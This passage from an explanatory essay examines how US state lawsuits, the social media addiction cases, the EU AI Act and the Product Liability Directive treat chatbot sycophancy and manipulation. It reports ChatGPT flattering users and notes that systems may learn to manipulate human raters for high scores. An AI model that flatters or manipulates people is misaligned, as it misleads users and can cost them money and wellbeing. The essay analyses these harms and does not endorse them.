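Florida's complaint describes fault in nearly all the ways that critics have. It refers to the "careless introduction" of ChatGPT, accuses Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life", and calls building a chatbot to act like a vulnerable teenager's friend reckless at best and wilful at worst. Klenk also used the words "utter disregard", but about failing to reveal reasons to people. Florida's accusation is about physical danger, so evidence for one accusation would not necessarily support the other.

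The word "willful" also has a broader meaning in this complaint than in everyday use. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and its law counts a violation as willful if the company knew "or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Oregon's consumer law defines the word in much the same way. A court could therefore find that OpenAI committed a willful violation through carelessness alone, without finding that it intended to deceive anyone.

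Gross negligence is closer to the charge of indifference. Florida's law on punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, defines it as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's life, safety or rights. Gross negligence is therefore one of the few questions that might require a court to decide whether OpenAI was indifferent.

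The man with the shop would find it hard to recover his financial loss in an ordinary negligence case, but Florida's claims about advertising might help him. In its complaint, Florida describes an advertisement in which ChatGPT helps a family tamale business with its prices, staff and machinery, and alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that the chatbot can make mistakes. If he relied on an advertisement like that, he could claim that OpenAI misled him about the product, whatever caused the chatbot's flattering answer.

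The eight states that sued in October also focus on misleading claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they amount to one argument made in eight courts. Montana adds privacy claims, and Iowa adds one about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* notes that Arizona challenges the chatbot's design as well as its marketing.

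In these suits, the states treat sycophancy mainly as evidence of manipulation and use it to argue that OpenAI's claims of safety were false. If OpenAI had told users that it trained ChatGPT partly to please them and that the chatbot's praise might be undeserved, it would be much harder to argue that the company had deceived them. But ChatGPT would still choose its answers without regard to users' reasons.

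The rule against unfair practices fits that case better. Under Florida law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A warning might help a user avoid the harm, but the court would still have to weigh what users gained from the flattery against what they lost.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, asking for at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general told reporters that no specific incident in the state had led to the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). In the complaint, Oregon accuses OpenAI both of ignoring the harm sycophancy would do and of planning the flattery itself. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* quotes the first accusation, that OpenAI released sycophantic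 chatbots "with little regard" to the damage they would do to children. Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* quotes the second, that the responses were "calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear". Oregon can win its consumer claim without proving either accusation.

OpenAI told Oregon much what it had told the other states: it is strengthening its safeguards and wants policies for the whole industry "and not just one company". A judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind its rivals, which is a fair reason to regulate them too but not a defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people. California had sued a day before Oregon, but over the security of OpenAI's model testing, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

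In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not establish that any company broke the law.

### Lessons from the social media cases

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI hope to repeat the success of lawsuits against social media companies. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars in damages. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains why the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June.

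The companies relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The judge replied that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the claimant, "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". The claimant could therefore win without blaming Meta for anyone's posts. Unlike the allegations against OpenAI, this finding followed a trial, but it covers only one user and may be overturned on appeal, where Meta says it expects to win. Lawyers are preparing for another round of test trials (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

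Meta also settled with state attorneys general in August. Oregon's settlement is worth $125 million, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). The settlement limits how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, blocks them overnight, and stops notifications during school hours. These terms restrict engagement directly, but the settlement does not establish that Meta's design was unlawful.

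Similar terms would do little about flattery. ChatGPT might still tell a teenager limited to an hour a day that a dangerous idea was brilliant. Endless scrolling harms people mainly by keeping them on an app, whereas a chatbot can persuade someone in five minutes to sign a lease. Limits on use would help people who become dependent on a chatbot, but to stop the flattery, a court would have to look at how the company trains and tests the model.

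Section 230 is probably less of an obstacle for claimants in chatbot cases. It protects a company from liability for information somebody else provided, and ChatGPT writes its own answers. According to National Law Review, AI companies are highly unlikely to succeed with this defence.

Free speech may be a bigger obstacle, because a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content than a social media app's. A jury can decide whether notifications kept a girl awake without reading any posts, but it has to read what ChatGPT wrote to a man to decide whether it flattered him. Claimants can answer that they are complaining about the reward signal, which the company chose before the model wrote any of those words. That seems to describe OpenAI's choice accurately, but claimants still have to show how the choice hurt them, and the harm came through the words.

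Some courts have also rejected claims about addictive design before trial. According to Mondaq's article on generative AI, a federal court in New York dismissed a case against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. In a state with that rule, people who suffered only financial or emotional harm would need another kind of claim.

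### The words "objective, or the effect"

European law addresses manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban covers techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

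The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. According to a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, the provider need not have intended the significant harm either. But the ban also includes the word "purposefully", which seems to require intention after all. If a technique is manipulative only when someone uses it on purpose, a company that rewarded approval without thinking of flattery would escape the ban, whatever the effect on users.

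The European Commission's 2025 guidelines largely avoid this result. They treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if it was designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to. They also say that a system can manipulate people even if neither its provider nor the business using it intended this. The system may have learned to do so from examples in its training data, or because manipulating human raters could earn it high scores. Critics of approval training fear the second possibility. The guidelines' reading resembles Klenk's, since both look for an aim in how a system works rather than in somebody's mind.

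The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could give more weight to "purposefully". Providers can also cite the same recital, which says that an intention to distort behaviour may be hard to assume where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. A company in 2025 would struggle to make this argument about flattery, which researchers had been measuring for years.

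The ban still covers much less than Klenk's account of manipulation. It might cover the man with the shop, because he lost his savings and the guidelines count financial harm. He would have to show that the praise appreciably impaired his judgement and that he would not have signed the lease without it. OpenAI could reply that he knew the rent and could have done the sum himself. Someone whose private poem got too much praise has suffered no significant harm, so the Act would not help her.

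Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine on this ground would establish that a system had manipulated people in the Act's sense, but not that the company had meant it to or had even been careless.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired ten months before that date. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

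The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals include software supplied as an online service. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in Europe. But the recitals also say that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a column's dangerously wrong advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make an Austrian newspaper defective. OpenAI could compare a bad answer to that column. Claimants would say that their complaint is about the software, which regularly produces bad answers because of how the company trained it. European courts will therefore probably face a version of the American argument over design and content.

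The directive, Europe's strictest rule on products, covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a user who became psychotic could claim without a physical injury. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of the man with the shop. He may have a better claim under American consumer law.

Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, because outsiders do not know how much weight a developer gives to approval. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would rarely work for flattery, which is easy to test for.

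The Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. European claimants must still rely mainly on national law to prove fault, although a new EU rule helps those who only need to prove a defect.

### Proposals to separate revenue from safety

All these rules apply to a product or to what a company says about it, but some American proposals would change how companies make decisions. In November, Georgetown Law (2025) published a list of measures by three former federal consumer protection officials. Under these measures, companies would separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about a model's safety, name the executives responsible for sycophancy, and stop rewarding executives for flattering designs that keep users coming back. A company that could not stop dangerous sycophancy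 would have to recall the product.

The list is a proposal, not a bill, and separation would be hard to achieve. Thumbs-up ratings both improve a chatbot and help sell it, so no company could assign them neatly to one side. It would be easier to let a safety team block a launch and forbid anyone responsible for growth to overrule it. The officials also suggest asking how often safety reviews have overridden plans to make money. The answers would be useful even if no law changed, because they would show whether a company ever gives up approval for its users' sake.

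In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably harm them in certain ways, such as by putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, or by pursuing engagement at the expense of safeguards. The bill did not require intent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on children's use of such products.

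### What a finding would show about blame

If a jury decides that ChatGPT's design was defective, it will have found that the product was too dangerous, but the company could still have cared about its users and tested carefully. A finding of negligence would mean the company was careless, in that it fell below a reasonable standard, though it could still have meant well. A finding of deception may mean only that the company's advertisements were misleading.

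A verdict for OpenAI could be just as hard to interpret, because it would not necessarily show that the company had done nothing wrong. If jurors thought the company had behaved badly but could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused a particular death, they would have to find in its favour. They might also conclude that the law does not compensate that kind of loss.

Settlements are the weakest evidence of guilt, because a company may pay to avoid the risk and expense of a trial even when it expects to win. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, but a trial would cost $20 million and losing would cost another $500 million. Its expected cost of going to trial is $70 million, so it would save money by settling for $60 million.

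Punitive damages, which Kristie Carrier is seeking, come closer to the moral question. In California she would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". A jury that found such conduct would be agreeing with much of what OpenAI's harshest critics say. Because the standard is so demanding, a jury's refusal to award punitive damages would not clear the company of milder disregard.

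California also allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was at fault. Jurors would look for a senior person who knew of the danger and ignored it, or who approved of someone else doing so. If a company's procedures favoured users' approval at every step but no single executive consciously disregarded the risk, the company might avoid punitive damages in California, even if Bant would say that its systems revealed its intentions.

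Documents disclosed before a trial may therefore be more useful than the verdict. They could show who read the testers' messages about the April 2025 update and how much weight OpenAI gave to thumbs-up ratings. If the cases settle first, the public may never see these documents.
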